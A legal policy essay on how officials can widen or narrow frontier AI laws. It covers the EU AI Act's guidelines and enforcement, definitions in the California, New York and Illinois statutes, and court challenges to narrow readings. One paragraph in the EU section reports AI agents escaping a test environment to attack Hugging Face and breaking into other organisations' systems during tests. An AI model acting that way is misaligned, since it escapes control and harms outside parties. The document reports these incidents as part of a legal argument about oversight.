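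The Commission is stricter about safeguards, and does not accept that a model should leave the top tier because its provider has reduced the risks or plans to. The model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. This is right, because otherwise a provider could escape the duty to maintain safeguards by pointing to the safeguards it has.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell who has won such an argument, since the guidelines do not commit the Commission to publishing acceptance decisions. However, Article 52(6) of the Act as passed requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Anyone could compare that list with Epoch's list of models above 10^25. A model missing from the Commission's list would be a good reason to ask whether the Commission had excluded it, but would not prove that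 it had. The provider might not have notified the Commission or might not offer the model in Europe, or Epoch's estimate might be wrong.

### Where the guidelines widen the law

The Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which the Act defines as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission counts internal use if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU, although a company that only uses a model internally has not obviously supplied it to anyone. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide on loans would be covered, even if no customer ever saw the model.

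The Commission based its treatment of internal use on recital 97, which exempts "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. It inferred that internal uses outside this exemption count as placing a model on the market. In EU law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot contradict it, so a company could argue that the Commission has gone beyond the definition of supply. The Commission would reply that the recital makes no sense unless some internal use is covered.

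The rule matters for frontier developers because dangerous incidents can happen before a release. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that in mid-July 2026 an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It also reports that later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act would probably cover a model that already helped to run a commercial service, but not one that a company had only tested.

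The Commission also extends the law to models that reach Europe indirectly. If an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU, the American developer is the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU. If it has, the Canadian company becomes the provider. Officials stretched the definition of a provider to include the Canadian company, which neither developed the model nor had it developed, so that somebody would be responsible for every general-purpose model used in the EU. They could have used the same reasoning to close the gap for modified models between 10^25 and the one-third threshold.

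A strict reading of an exemption also widens a law. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from preparing most of the technical documentation. The Commission denies this exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use or require a further licence above a certain number of users. It also denies it to models available only on the provider's own platform if users have to pay or see advertisements there. This reading of "free and open-source" is fair, and it stops companies from using the label to avoid paperwork while keeping control of the model.

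The Commission counts everything the provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the model. This widens the systemic-risk duties, because a provider must keep assessing the model as it develops and cannot treat an unreleased new version as a separate research project. But it also delays the duties for some models. Under Article 111(3), providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

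For example, a company releases a model in spring 2025 and in 2026 gives it another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. In April, the AI Office would have presumed that this much training significantly changed the systemic risk and created a distinct model, which would have had to comply on release. Under the final text, the new version is still the 2025 model, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not define where one model ends and another begins, so the Commission was entitled to choose. But combined with the transitional rule, its choice could exempt some of the most capable models on the market for up to two years. This narrowing is probably the easiest in the guidelines to miss, because the two passages are about twenty pages apart and the first looks like a widening.

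### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A few days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. A team that small has a strong incentive to rely on simple numerical criteria and avoid examining exceptions.

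The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on the 26th. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. In the other, it asked about copyright and training data.

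Reports differ on how many companies received questions. Euractiv wrote that more than 30 had received the copyright questions alone. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that about ten companies had been contacted about security and about 20 about copyright, and confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. Her figures are probably right, because they fit the total of more than 30 that the Commission gave on 1 September.

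These requests were more about compliance than scope, but they depended on decisions about scope. Mätzler reports that the AI Office expected providers to have already checked whether they met the criteria for general-purpose models and for systemic risk, and that it sent additional questions to providers in the top tier. The office must therefore have a working view of who belongs in each tier. The copyright requests may be the first to test the 10^23 criterion. They went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Such a company could reply that its model is not general-purpose, and the AI Office would then have to accept that answer or explain why it was wrong.

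On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission's practical powers have grown since 10 August, when rules took effect on how providers must give it access to a model and how it appoints independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). With that access, officials could check some of a provider's claims about a model's abilities themselves.

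The Commission has been able to accept or reject rebuttals, and to designate models, since August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. Neither Euractiv nor Mondaq mentions a decision to exclude a model in its account of the first requests. This is only weak evidence that there was no such decision, because a company whose model was excluded from the top tier has no reason to publicize it.

Complaints may make the first disputes public. The AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. If such a business asked for documentation of a model trained with 3 × 10^22 operations, and the developer refused because the model was below the compute threshold, the business could complain that the model is still general-purpose under paragraph 20. The AI Office's response would show whether the exception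 for smaller models has any practical effect.

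## Finding the open phrases in American frontier AI laws

In 2024, a careful reader of the AI Act could have predicted that "significant generality" would need a number, and that someone would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Readers can find similar open phrases in the California, New York and Illinois state laws by marking every word in the definitions that an official could tighten without openly contradicting the text. For each word, they can write down the widest and narrowest plausible readings, invent a model or company that the two readings treat differently, and check which treatment fits the rest of the statute.

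The wording in the table comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly.

| Phrase | What depends on it | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trained on a broad data set" | Whether the law covers the model | Varied data of any kind | Several kinds of data |
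| "designed for generality of output" | Whether the law covers the model | The model can produce output useful for many purposes | The developer advertises it for many purposes |
| "material modifications" | Which operations count towards 10^26 | Any change that matters to what the model can do | Changes above a set share of the original compute |
| "substantially modified version" | When a new transparency report is due | A large change in abilities or risk | A large amount of extra training |
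| "initiated the training" | When a company becomes a frontier developer | At the start of the run | Once the run passes 10^26 operations |
| "affiliates" | Whose revenue counts towards $500 million | Companies with power over the developer's decisions, or under the same power | Companies linked by a majority of votes |
| "deploy" | When a transparency report is due | Any access for outsiders who use the model in their own work | General release only |

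Purpose is easiest to establish in California, where section 5(b) of SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally. A liberal reading does not always mean wide coverage, because one of the law's stated aims is to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. An earlier Illinois bill had findings much like California's, but the enacted Illinois law has none, so readers have to rely more on how its provisions fit together.

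### Models built for one kind of work

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on text and code, and sells it only as a coding tool. On the narrow reading, the company designed the model for a single kind of output, so it is not a foundation model and the law doesn't apply. On the wide reading, code counts as general output because a program can do almost anything.

The wide reading is better. All three laws include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight in their definition of catastrophic risk, and a strong coding model is an obvious candidate for carrying out such an attack. Developers' transparency reports must also list a model's intended uses, output types and any general restrictions on its use, so legislators evidently expected some frontier models to have limited uses. If coverage depended on a model's advertised purpose, a company could avoid the law by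 changing how it advertises the model.

The history of SB 53 gives this reading some support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft that required developers to explain how, if at all, they excluded models from their safety protocols for posing no material catastrophic risk. The enacted law has no such passage, and a large developer's framework must apply to its frontier models, with no exception for low-risk ones. But the deletion also removed a useful disclosure, because a developer that decides its coding model is not a foundation model does not have to explain that decision to anyone.

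A model trained only on DNA is a harder case. Genomes from 100,000 species could well be "a broad data set", and the laws list biological weapons among the catastrophic risks. But the model must also be designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and a court that ignored these conditions would be rewriting the definition. The narrow reading, which excludes the model, is probably right, even though covering it would serve the laws' purpose.

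### Substantial modifications

A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model. Suppose it takes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 4 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, only 2% of the original compute, which makes the model far better at breaking into computers. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and the old summary would now be badly out of date. Judging the modification by its effect rather than by the amount of compute would therefore better serve the purpose of the report.

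The developer will usually be the first to interpret the phrase. All three laws require a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. The developer could write that only a one-third increase in compute qualifies. An attorney general could still argue that the method was wrong, because the duty to describe a method doesn't give the developer power to define the statute's words. But that case would be awkward to bring against a company that had followed its published framework, as the law requires. A developer that later changed its method would leave a public record, because it must publish any material modification to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Developers with too little revenue to count as large need no framework, so outsiders may never learn what method they use.

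The clause that counts training compute uses "material" instead of "substantial". Courts usually assume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words, so a modification could be material enough to count towards 10^26 but not substantial enough to require a report. It would also be odd for "material" to mean a fixed share of compute, because the same laws apply the word to risks, false statements and changes to a framework, none of which involve compute.

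According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let the Secretary of Commerce write criteria for both words. None of the three state laws names anyone to write such criteria.

### Companies that control a developer

The laws define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, but do not define control. Suppose a laboratory has $200 million in annual revenue and one of its investors has $50 billion in annual revenue. The investor holds 40% of the votes, but a contract lets it appoint the laboratory's chief executive and approve its budget. If control requires a majority of votes, the laboratory stays below the $500 million revenue threshold. If control means the power to direct a company, the investor's revenue counts toward the threshold, so the laboratory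 is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework.

American securities rules define an affiliate in almost the same words, and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, contracts or otherwise. The New York and Illinois laws also support the wide reading. They require large developers to file disclosure statements that list owners with at least 5% of a private company, or 50% of a public one, so the legislators could have set a percentage in the definition of an affiliate too, but didn't.

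California has no such filing, but its Legislature told the Department of Technology that the large frontier developer category should cover "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory backed and run by a $50 billion company fits that description.

The narrow reading would be hard to detect because only large frontier developers have to file ownership details. A laboratory that decided it had no affiliates would therefore never file the information that might prove it wrong.

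### Early access and internal use

To "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count. Suppose a developer gives 40 companies an unreleased model for six months to look for flaws in their own software, and asks how well it worked. The developer could call this an evaluation, but the companies would probably say they were using the model.

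The grammar slightly favors the developer, because the party making the model available seems to be the one whose purpose matters. But if asking for feedback were enough, a developer could postpone the transparency report through almost any early release. The report is due before or at deployment, when outsiders can first misuse the model. The wide reading therefore fits better, unless the companies are mainly testing the model.

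Illinois adds "researching" the model to the exception, which clearly exempts giving access to academics who study how a model behaves. An official might stretch the exception to academics who use the model to study something else, such as viruses, but the words refer to research on the model itself.

Use by the developer's own staff is not deployment. A large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but a frontier developer with less revenue need not. It therefore matters where internal use ends. For example, it is unclear whether a developer that lets its parent company's 100,000 employees use a model has given access to a third party. The laws expressly combine affiliates when they count revenue but not when they define deployment, which suggests that a separate company in the same group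 is a third party. This isn't conclusive, since people often describe use within a corporate group as internal.

### Where the three texts differ

Illinois copied California's definition of a frontier model, as New York had done, but left the words "has used, or intends to use" out of its definition of a frontier developer.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue starts its first frontier training run in Illinois in March 2027. It plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 270 days, so it will pass 10^26 after 90 days. California's and New York's wording would make the company a frontier developer on the first day. In Illinois, it could argue that it only becomes one on day 90, when its compute meets the definition. The first day is the better reading, because the Illinois law forbids a large frontier developer to "develop" a frontier model without a current disclosure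 statement, and that rule makes little sense if it starts partway through development.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so about $90,000 would be at stake in the dispute. Even that is uncertain, because the penalty clauses in both New York and Illinois refer to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines. The term is almost certainly a drafting error, meant to refer to a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer. But an official who wanted to spare some companies could define it using a higher compute threshold, and the clarification would appear to help everyone.

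The omission in Illinois also weakens the argument that a company escapes the law if someone else did most of the training, because the state's definition of a developer does not depend on how much compute "the person has used". The New York and Illinois laws are also better suited than California's SB 53 to cases where companies split the work on purpose. Both define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which could make two cooperating subsidiaries one developer, while SB 53 has no such definition.

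New York's law also has an open phrase. It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If a developer's staff in Manhattan use an unreleased model that runs on computers in Virginia, the model is arguably operating partly in New York. An official could narrow the law considerably by considering only where the computers are.

### Who could publish a narrowing

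The bodies that apply these laws have very different powers.

| Body | Power under the law | Document to watch |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Only official who can sue for penalties; no power to make rules | Opinion or enforcement policy |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and summaries; may make regulations to designate federal incident-reporting standards | Reporting form or instructions |
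| California Department of Technology | Recommends new definitions each year | Yearly report |
| New York office within the Department of Financial Services | May make rules to implement the law "as needed"; sets the disclosure form; can impose daily penalties | Regulation, form or FAQ |
| New York Attorney General | Can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Enforcement policy |
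| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Sets the disclosure form; designates federal standards; can impose daily penalties; no general rulemaking clause | Form or web page |
| Illinois Attorney General | Only official who can sue for the main penalties; the agency must consult the office on incident reporting and federal standards | Opinion or enforcement policy |

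New York's new office is the most likely source of a binding definition. It could probably issue a regulation explaining "generality of output" or setting criteria for a substantial modification, though it could not drop reinforcement learning from the compute count. The clause granting this power also mentions extra reporting and publication requirements, so legislators seem to have expected the office to add to the law more than subtract from it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office shares enforcement with the Attorney General, who might read the same phrase differently.

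Two features of the New York and Illinois laws would make it easier to notice if officials narrowed the definition. Each state must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can see which companies are missing. Large developers also share the cost of running the regime. If ten companies split it equally and officials excluded five, the other five would pay twice as much and have good reason to ask why.

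The enacted Illinois text requires the agency to issue guidance documents only when a designated federal standard no longer meets the law's conditions. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as directing the agency to "issue guidance", which can make the agency's power seem broader than it is.

But the power to designate a standard is considerable. In California and New York, officials must designate a federal standard by regulation, and a developer that follows the standard satisfies only the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, the agency can use its website to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer that opts in and complies with it satisfies the whole Act. Suppose the agency designated federal guidance that later covered only models trained with more than 10^27 operations. A developer whose model used 3 × 10^26 could argue that it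 complied fully, because the guidance required nothing of it. The agency should then withdraw the designation, since the standard must be substantially equivalent to the Illinois law. Until it did, federal officials would in effect have narrowed a state statute.

California's published material so far is practical. As of May 2026, the California Department of Technology page on the law repeated the three definitions word for word without interpreting them. The department said it might publish the comments it received, with commenters' names, which could show how companies read the phrases. As of August, the reporting page in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* linked to a portal for incidents and internal-use summaries but did not explain who counts as a frontier developer.

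In New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect in January 2027, the disclosure forms are the best place to look first. A form has to state who should fill it in, and one line of its instructions could settle what "affiliates" or "develop" means in practice.

### Borrowed readings and federal preemption

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. A company's lawyers are therefore likely to apply the first official reading of a phrase everywhere, and a small agency may well copy it to save work. The wording could also spread to Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a failed bill there had the same 10^26 and $500 million tests, and that its sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

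No state has to follow another state's interpretation. American courts often presume that a legislature that copies another state's statute also adopts that state's existing court decisions on it, but there were no such decisions on SB 53 for New York or Illinois to adopt. A later interpretation from California or New York can only be persuasive, and how much weight it deserves depends on how closely the statutes' wording matches. A California opinion that relied on "intends to use" would be of little help in Illinois.

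A wide reading by one state also has more effect in other states than a narrow one. If California alone decided that early access for 40 companies was deployment, the developer would have to publish its report, and people in every state could read it. The developer could avoid publishing only if every state with a similar law accepted the narrow reading, since it would otherwise still have to satisfy states such as New York and Illinois. A narrow reading by a single state can, however, remove that state's penalties at once.

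Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would remove much of this protection. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws at the end of November 2026 were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, but the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which gives cautious state officials a reason to interpret those laws narrowly.

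The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not their rules on later use. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the three frontier laws most. Federal officials would then have been the main interpreters of almost the same definition, and if they read it narrowly, that reading would have applied nationwide, with no state enforcing a wider one.

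If New York's office adopted a wide reading by regulation, a company newly covered by the law could argue that the regulation imposed "new substantive obligations", which the FRONTIER Act's July text would have barred. A narrow reading would not raise that objection, so the clause would have pushed state officials toward narrow readings.

Trahan's rewrite would spare only state laws more protective than the federal one, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws qualify. That decision would probably have to take into account how states apply their definitions as well as how they wrote them. A state that narrowed its definition through guidance could then make its law weaker than the federal one and lose the law.

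## Challenging a narrowing in court

Although a developer can sue when officials wrongly apply a frontier AI law to it, it has no reason to challenge a wrongful exemption, so any challenge to a narrowing has to come from someone else. A narrowing reduces protection for all members of the public in the same way, and courts often refuse to hear people whose complaint is no different from anyone else's.

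A court asked to correct a narrowing must decide first whether it can review the document, then whether the challenger may sue, then whether the document is unlawful and, if it is, what the court can order.

Suppose Congress passes a frontier AI law whose duties all begin when a developer "deploys" a model. Like California's law, it defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use. The Commerce Department, which enforces the law, tells its staff in a memorandum that a model is not deployed if nobody can download or buy it. One developer offers its new model free on a website with 50 million users and publishes no transparency report.

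### Whether a court can review the memorandum

The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows federal courts to review only "final" agency action. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision settles someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. In that case, federal wildlife officials had advised another agency that its irrigation project threatened two endangered species of fish, and ranchers who stood to lose water sued. The advice was not formally binding, but the Court held that it was final because it changed the other agency's legal position. That agency could legally harm some of the fish if it followed the officials' conditions.

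The Commerce memorandum meets the first condition if it is in force and not a draft. The second condition, that it has legal consequences, is harder to meet. The best precedent is *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a peat company to challenge a formal finding that its land contained protected waters. The law firm Severson explains that the opposite finding would have given the company five years' immunity from prosecution. If Commerce promised developers that they could rely on its memorandum, a challenger could argue that the promise was also a legal consequence. The argument would be weaker if the department called the memorandum non-binding advice, although some courts look at whether staff treat such advice as binding in practice.

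Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, notes that the second condition overlaps with the test for whether a rule is legislative or mere guidance. The condition therefore seems to stop courts from reviewing guidance until the agency has enforced it against someone. A company that guidance wrongly includes may have to wait for an enforcement action before it can sue. When guidance narrows the definition, there may never be an enforcement action, because the officials have decided not to act.

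A second obstacle is that US courts presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. The Supreme Court set out this presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. Prisoners sentenced to death had asked it to act because the FDA had approved the drugs only for medical purposes. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its resources and its chances of success, which judges are badly placed to do, and that an agency generally does not coerce anyone by refusing to act.

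A challenger can rebut the presumption by showing that the statute limits the agency's discretion. The justices gave the example of a union election law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a member's complaint and "shall" sue if there is probable cause to believe someone broke the law. A frontier AI law under which the department "may" seek penalties would not be enough.

In a footnote, the justices left open whether courts could review two other kinds of refusal, one based "solely on the belief that it lacks jurisdiction" and one based on a general policy so extreme that the agency has abdicated its responsibilities. The Commerce memorandum resembles the first, since staff will leave free models alone because they think the law does not cover them. But because of the word "solely", officials could easily avoid that category by giving a second reason. The FDA had told the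 prisoners both that its jurisdiction was unclear and that it would have declined to act anyway, and the Court relied only on the agency's discretion to decline. A careful government lawyer would add to the memorandum that Commerce would leave free models alone even if the law covered them.

The challenger could reply that the memorandum is a general statement of law, whereas the FDA was deciding what to do about one complaint. The federal appeals court in Washington has drawn this distinction and is more willing to review general statements. An argument that the department has abdicated its duty to enforce the law would probably fail, because the department would still be enforcing it against models that people can buy or download. Courts are reluctant to accept this argument even in stronger cases. A Justice Department brief describes an appeals court rejecting it when the Nuclear Regulatory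 Commission declined to take enforcement action. According to *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), the Supreme Court has suggested that agencies may not abdicate enforcement, but has also called the executive's discretion over prosecutions "absolute".

A challenger can get round *Heckler* by petitioning the department to issue a regulation under which free models count as deployed, and suing if it refuses. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, contrasts *Heckler* with *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court reviewed a refusal to make rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it did not think they were "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act. The Court held that the Act's definition plainly included them. This is probably the best-known American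 case in which outsiders overturned a narrow reading of a definition, but the judgment came more than seven years after the petition.

### Who may sue in a federal court

The leading case on who may sue was a challenge to a regulation that narrowed a statutory duty. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials about projects that could threaten a listed species. The officials' 1978 regulation applied this duty to projects abroad, but a new regulation in 1986 limited it to the United States and the high seas. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, asked the courts to restore the earlier reading, and won in the trial court and in the appeals court.

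The US Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) reversed those rulings without deciding which reading was right. To have standing, meaning the right to bring a case, a challenger must show three things:

1. It has suffered an injury that is concrete, particular to it, and either actual or imminent.
2. The injury is fairly traceable to the conduct it is challenging.
3. A favourable judgment is likely to remedy the injury.

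A company that an agency regulates can usually show injury, causation and redressability easily. When a plaintiff complains that the agency has failed to regulate someone else, "much more is needed", the Supreme Court wrote in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992), because the result depends on how that other person responds. Two members of the wildlife group had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where American agencies were helping to fund or oversee projects, and hoped to return to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards. Neither had definite plans, so the Court found no imminent injury. It also held that Congress could not solve the problem by letting "any person" sue, because federal courts cannot hear a case brought by someone with no concrete injury.

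The narrower regulation stayed in force, although every court that had ruled on its meaning had rejected it. The four challengers discussed below would face the same test.

#### A safety group

A group that argued only that unreported models make a catastrophe more likely would almost certainly lose, because everyone shares that risk and nobody can say when the catastrophe would happen. Spending money to oppose the memorandum would not help either. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing that way.

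The group would have a stronger case if it complained about the missing report. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted a lobbying organisation to disclose its donors and spending. The Federal Election Commission had decided that the organisation was not a "political committee", the category subject to the disclosure duties. The Supreme Court held that the voters had standing because they could not get information that, on their reading, the law required the organisation to publish. A transparency report is also a public document. The group would need a member with a practical use for it, such as a hospital's head of security deciding whether staff may use the free model. This argument would fail if developers only had to send their reports to the government in confidence.

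*Akins* does not solve the group's problem with *Heckler*, because election law expressly allowed people to seek review when the commission dismissed their complaints. The group would have to rely on the open question in *Heckler*'s footnote or start by petitioning for a regulation.

#### A competitor

A rival that sells access to its own model has to publish reports that the free website's operator does not. Courts generally accept that a company suffers an injury when an agency relaxes the rules for its direct competitor. The rival must also show that its interest is arguably among those the statute protects. A commercial interest may qualify even under a law about catastrophic risk, since the US Supreme Court let the ranchers in *Bennett* rely on the Endangered Species Act although their concern was economic.

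Banks won a similar case in 1998. Federal law limited each credit union to groups with a common bond, such as a shared employer. From 1982 the regulator read this as allowing several unrelated groups in one credit union, as long as each group had its own bond. The Supreme Court held that competing banks could sue and that the regulator's reading contradicted the statute. Congress amended the statute within six months to allow what the regulator had permitted.

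A competitor therefore has the best chance of the four in federal court. But it may not want to sue, because the department also regulates it, and a company with its own models might prefer a narrow definition.

#### A whistleblower

Suppose an employee of the free website's developer tells her managers that they have to publish a report. They show her the memorandum and later dismiss her for raising the matter. If the law protects whistleblowers, she can sue the developer. Her dismissal is plainly an injury, and because she is not suing the department, she does not need to show final agency action or overcome *Heckler*.

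A judge hearing a fired whistleblower's lawsuit might never decide what "deploy" means. Whistleblower laws often protect anyone who reasonably believes that the employer broke the law, so the employee could win even if Commerce's memorandum interpreted the word correctly. The developer would cite the memorandum to argue that her belief was unreasonable. If she won, the judgment would bind only the developer, and Commerce could leave the memorandum in place. An employee who keeps her job has no injury of her own to sue over, though she could still report what she knows to officials.

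#### A state legislature

A state legislature would probably have the weakest claim to standing. In 2015 the Supreme Court let Arizona's legislature sue over a measure that took away the legislature's power to draw electoral districts, but the Commerce memorandum takes no power from a legislature. If the federal law also barred states from regulating frontier models, the legislature could complain that neither federal nor state law now covered the free website. The Commerce Department would answer that Congress had caused that injury by enacting the bar.

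The state itself, usually represented by its attorney general, has somewhat better prospects. Massachusetts had standing to sue the EPA because rising seas were taking its coastal land. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), eight justices agreed that two states lacked standing to challenge federal guidelines on whom to arrest under immigration law, even though the states said the policy cost them money.

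If the memorandum interpreted the state's own law, the legislature could undo the narrowing without going to court by adding "whether or not for payment" to the definition of "deploy". But a governor who liked the memorandum might veto the bill.

The limits on standing in *Lujan* come from the federal Constitution and do not bind state courts. California's courts sometimes let citizens enforce an official's public duty without showing a personal injury. Anyone may also ask the state's Office of Administrative Law to decide whether a guideline is an unlawful "underground regulation". A safety group would therefore have a better chance against a narrow reading of SB 53 than against the same reading of a federal law.

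### Testing guidelines in the European Union

Private challengers in the EU face a strict test if they go directly to the EU's own courts. In *Plaumann* (1963), a German importer of clementines asked the Court of Justice to annul a Commission decision that refused to let Germany reduce its customs duty on the fruit. Because the decision was addressed to Germany, the importer had to show that it was of "direct and individual concern" to the company. The Court held that a decision concerns someone individually only if it affects them because of attributes peculiar to them, or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. The company failed because anyone could start importing clementines. Since 2009 private parties have not had to show individual concern to challenge certain regulatory acts, but the act must still have binding legal effects.

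Guidelines usually don't have binding legal effects. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021). The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks design and sell retail products, and the French regulator announced that it complied with them. The French Banking Federation challenged that announcement before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

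The Court of Justice held that nobody could bring an action to annul the guidelines, because they had no binding effects. However, it could still rule on their validity when a national court asked it to, and EU law did not require the federation to show that the guidelines were of direct and individual concern to it. The Court added that it had to review strictly whether the agency had stayed within its powers, because an agency free to issue any guidelines it liked could upset the division of powers between EU institutions. According to the Court's press release, it upheld the guidelines, although its Advocate General, who advises it on cases, had concluded that the agency lacked the power to issue them.

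This route depends on the national court referring the case to the Court of Justice. Quelhas describes how the same federation later challenged the banking agency's guidelines, and the Conseil d'État did not refer the case.

This route would be harder to use against the Commission's AI guidelines. The French federation could challenge its national regulator's announcement, but the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models itself, so there is no equivalent national measure to challenge. A challenger would need a genuine dispute in which the guidelines mattered. Suppose the Commission adopted the Commerce Department's reading, and a startup that had built a product on the free model sued the developer for its technical documentation. The national court could ask the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid, or what the AI Act meant. Asking what the Act meant would be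 enough here, because it expressly covers models supplied "free of charge".

A safety group could not challenge the guidelines in a national court without a legal dispute that they affect. A dismissed whistleblower might be able to, if the guidelines affected the outcome of an employment case. National governments don't have to show individual concern, but they cannot have non-binding acts annulled either. Belgium tried this with a Commission recommendation on online gambling and lost in 2018.

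### What makes guidance unlawful

If an American court ruled on the meaning of "deploy", it would look for the best reading of the statute and give the department's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. The department would probably lose. A developer can make a model available for use without charging for it or offering it as a download, and a law about catastrophic risk makes little sense if it exempts a model with 50 million users because they use it for free. The memorandum would be correct, though, about models that only the developer's own staff can use, since those are not available to a third party.

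English courts have developed the law further where officials defend themselves by pointing to their discretion. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), decided by the House of Lords, dairy farmers in south-east England had complained about the prices set by the national milk board. They received 1.19 pence a gallon more than farmers in the far west and thought the difference should be about 3.5 pence, but other regions outvoted them on the board. The minister could refer such complaints to a committee of investigation, but he refused, claiming that his discretion was "unfettered".

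The law lords ruled against the minister. Lord Reid explained that Parliament had given him the discretion so that he would promote the policy and objects of the Act, and that the court decides what those are. A minister may not use a discretion to thwart those objects, whether because he has misread the Act "or for any other reason". An English court could apply this principle to a regulator that admitted a law covered free models but decided never to enforce it against them. It would also be more likely than an American federal court to hear a safety group. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, successfully challenged British aid for a dam in Malaysia, although the decision had not affected the group itself.

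In 1976 the Court of Appeal held that government guidance to the Civil Aviation Authority was unlawful because it contradicted the authority's objectives in the Civil Aviation Act 1971, according to the case summary *Laker Airways v Department of Trade*. Those objectives included opportunities for at least one major British airline that the state did not control. The authority had licensed Laker to run Skytrain, a cheap service between London and New York. A new government then issued guidance that each long-haul route should have only one British airline, which would have obliged the authority to revoke Laker's licence. The court held that the minister could use guidance to help the authority reach a decision, but not to compel one.

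Hansard (1976), the official record of debates, shows that both Houses of Parliament had approved the guidance by resolution. The court still held it unlawful. Similarly, if a frontier AI law let legislators approve guidance by a simple vote, a court could still hold that the guidance contradicted the statute.

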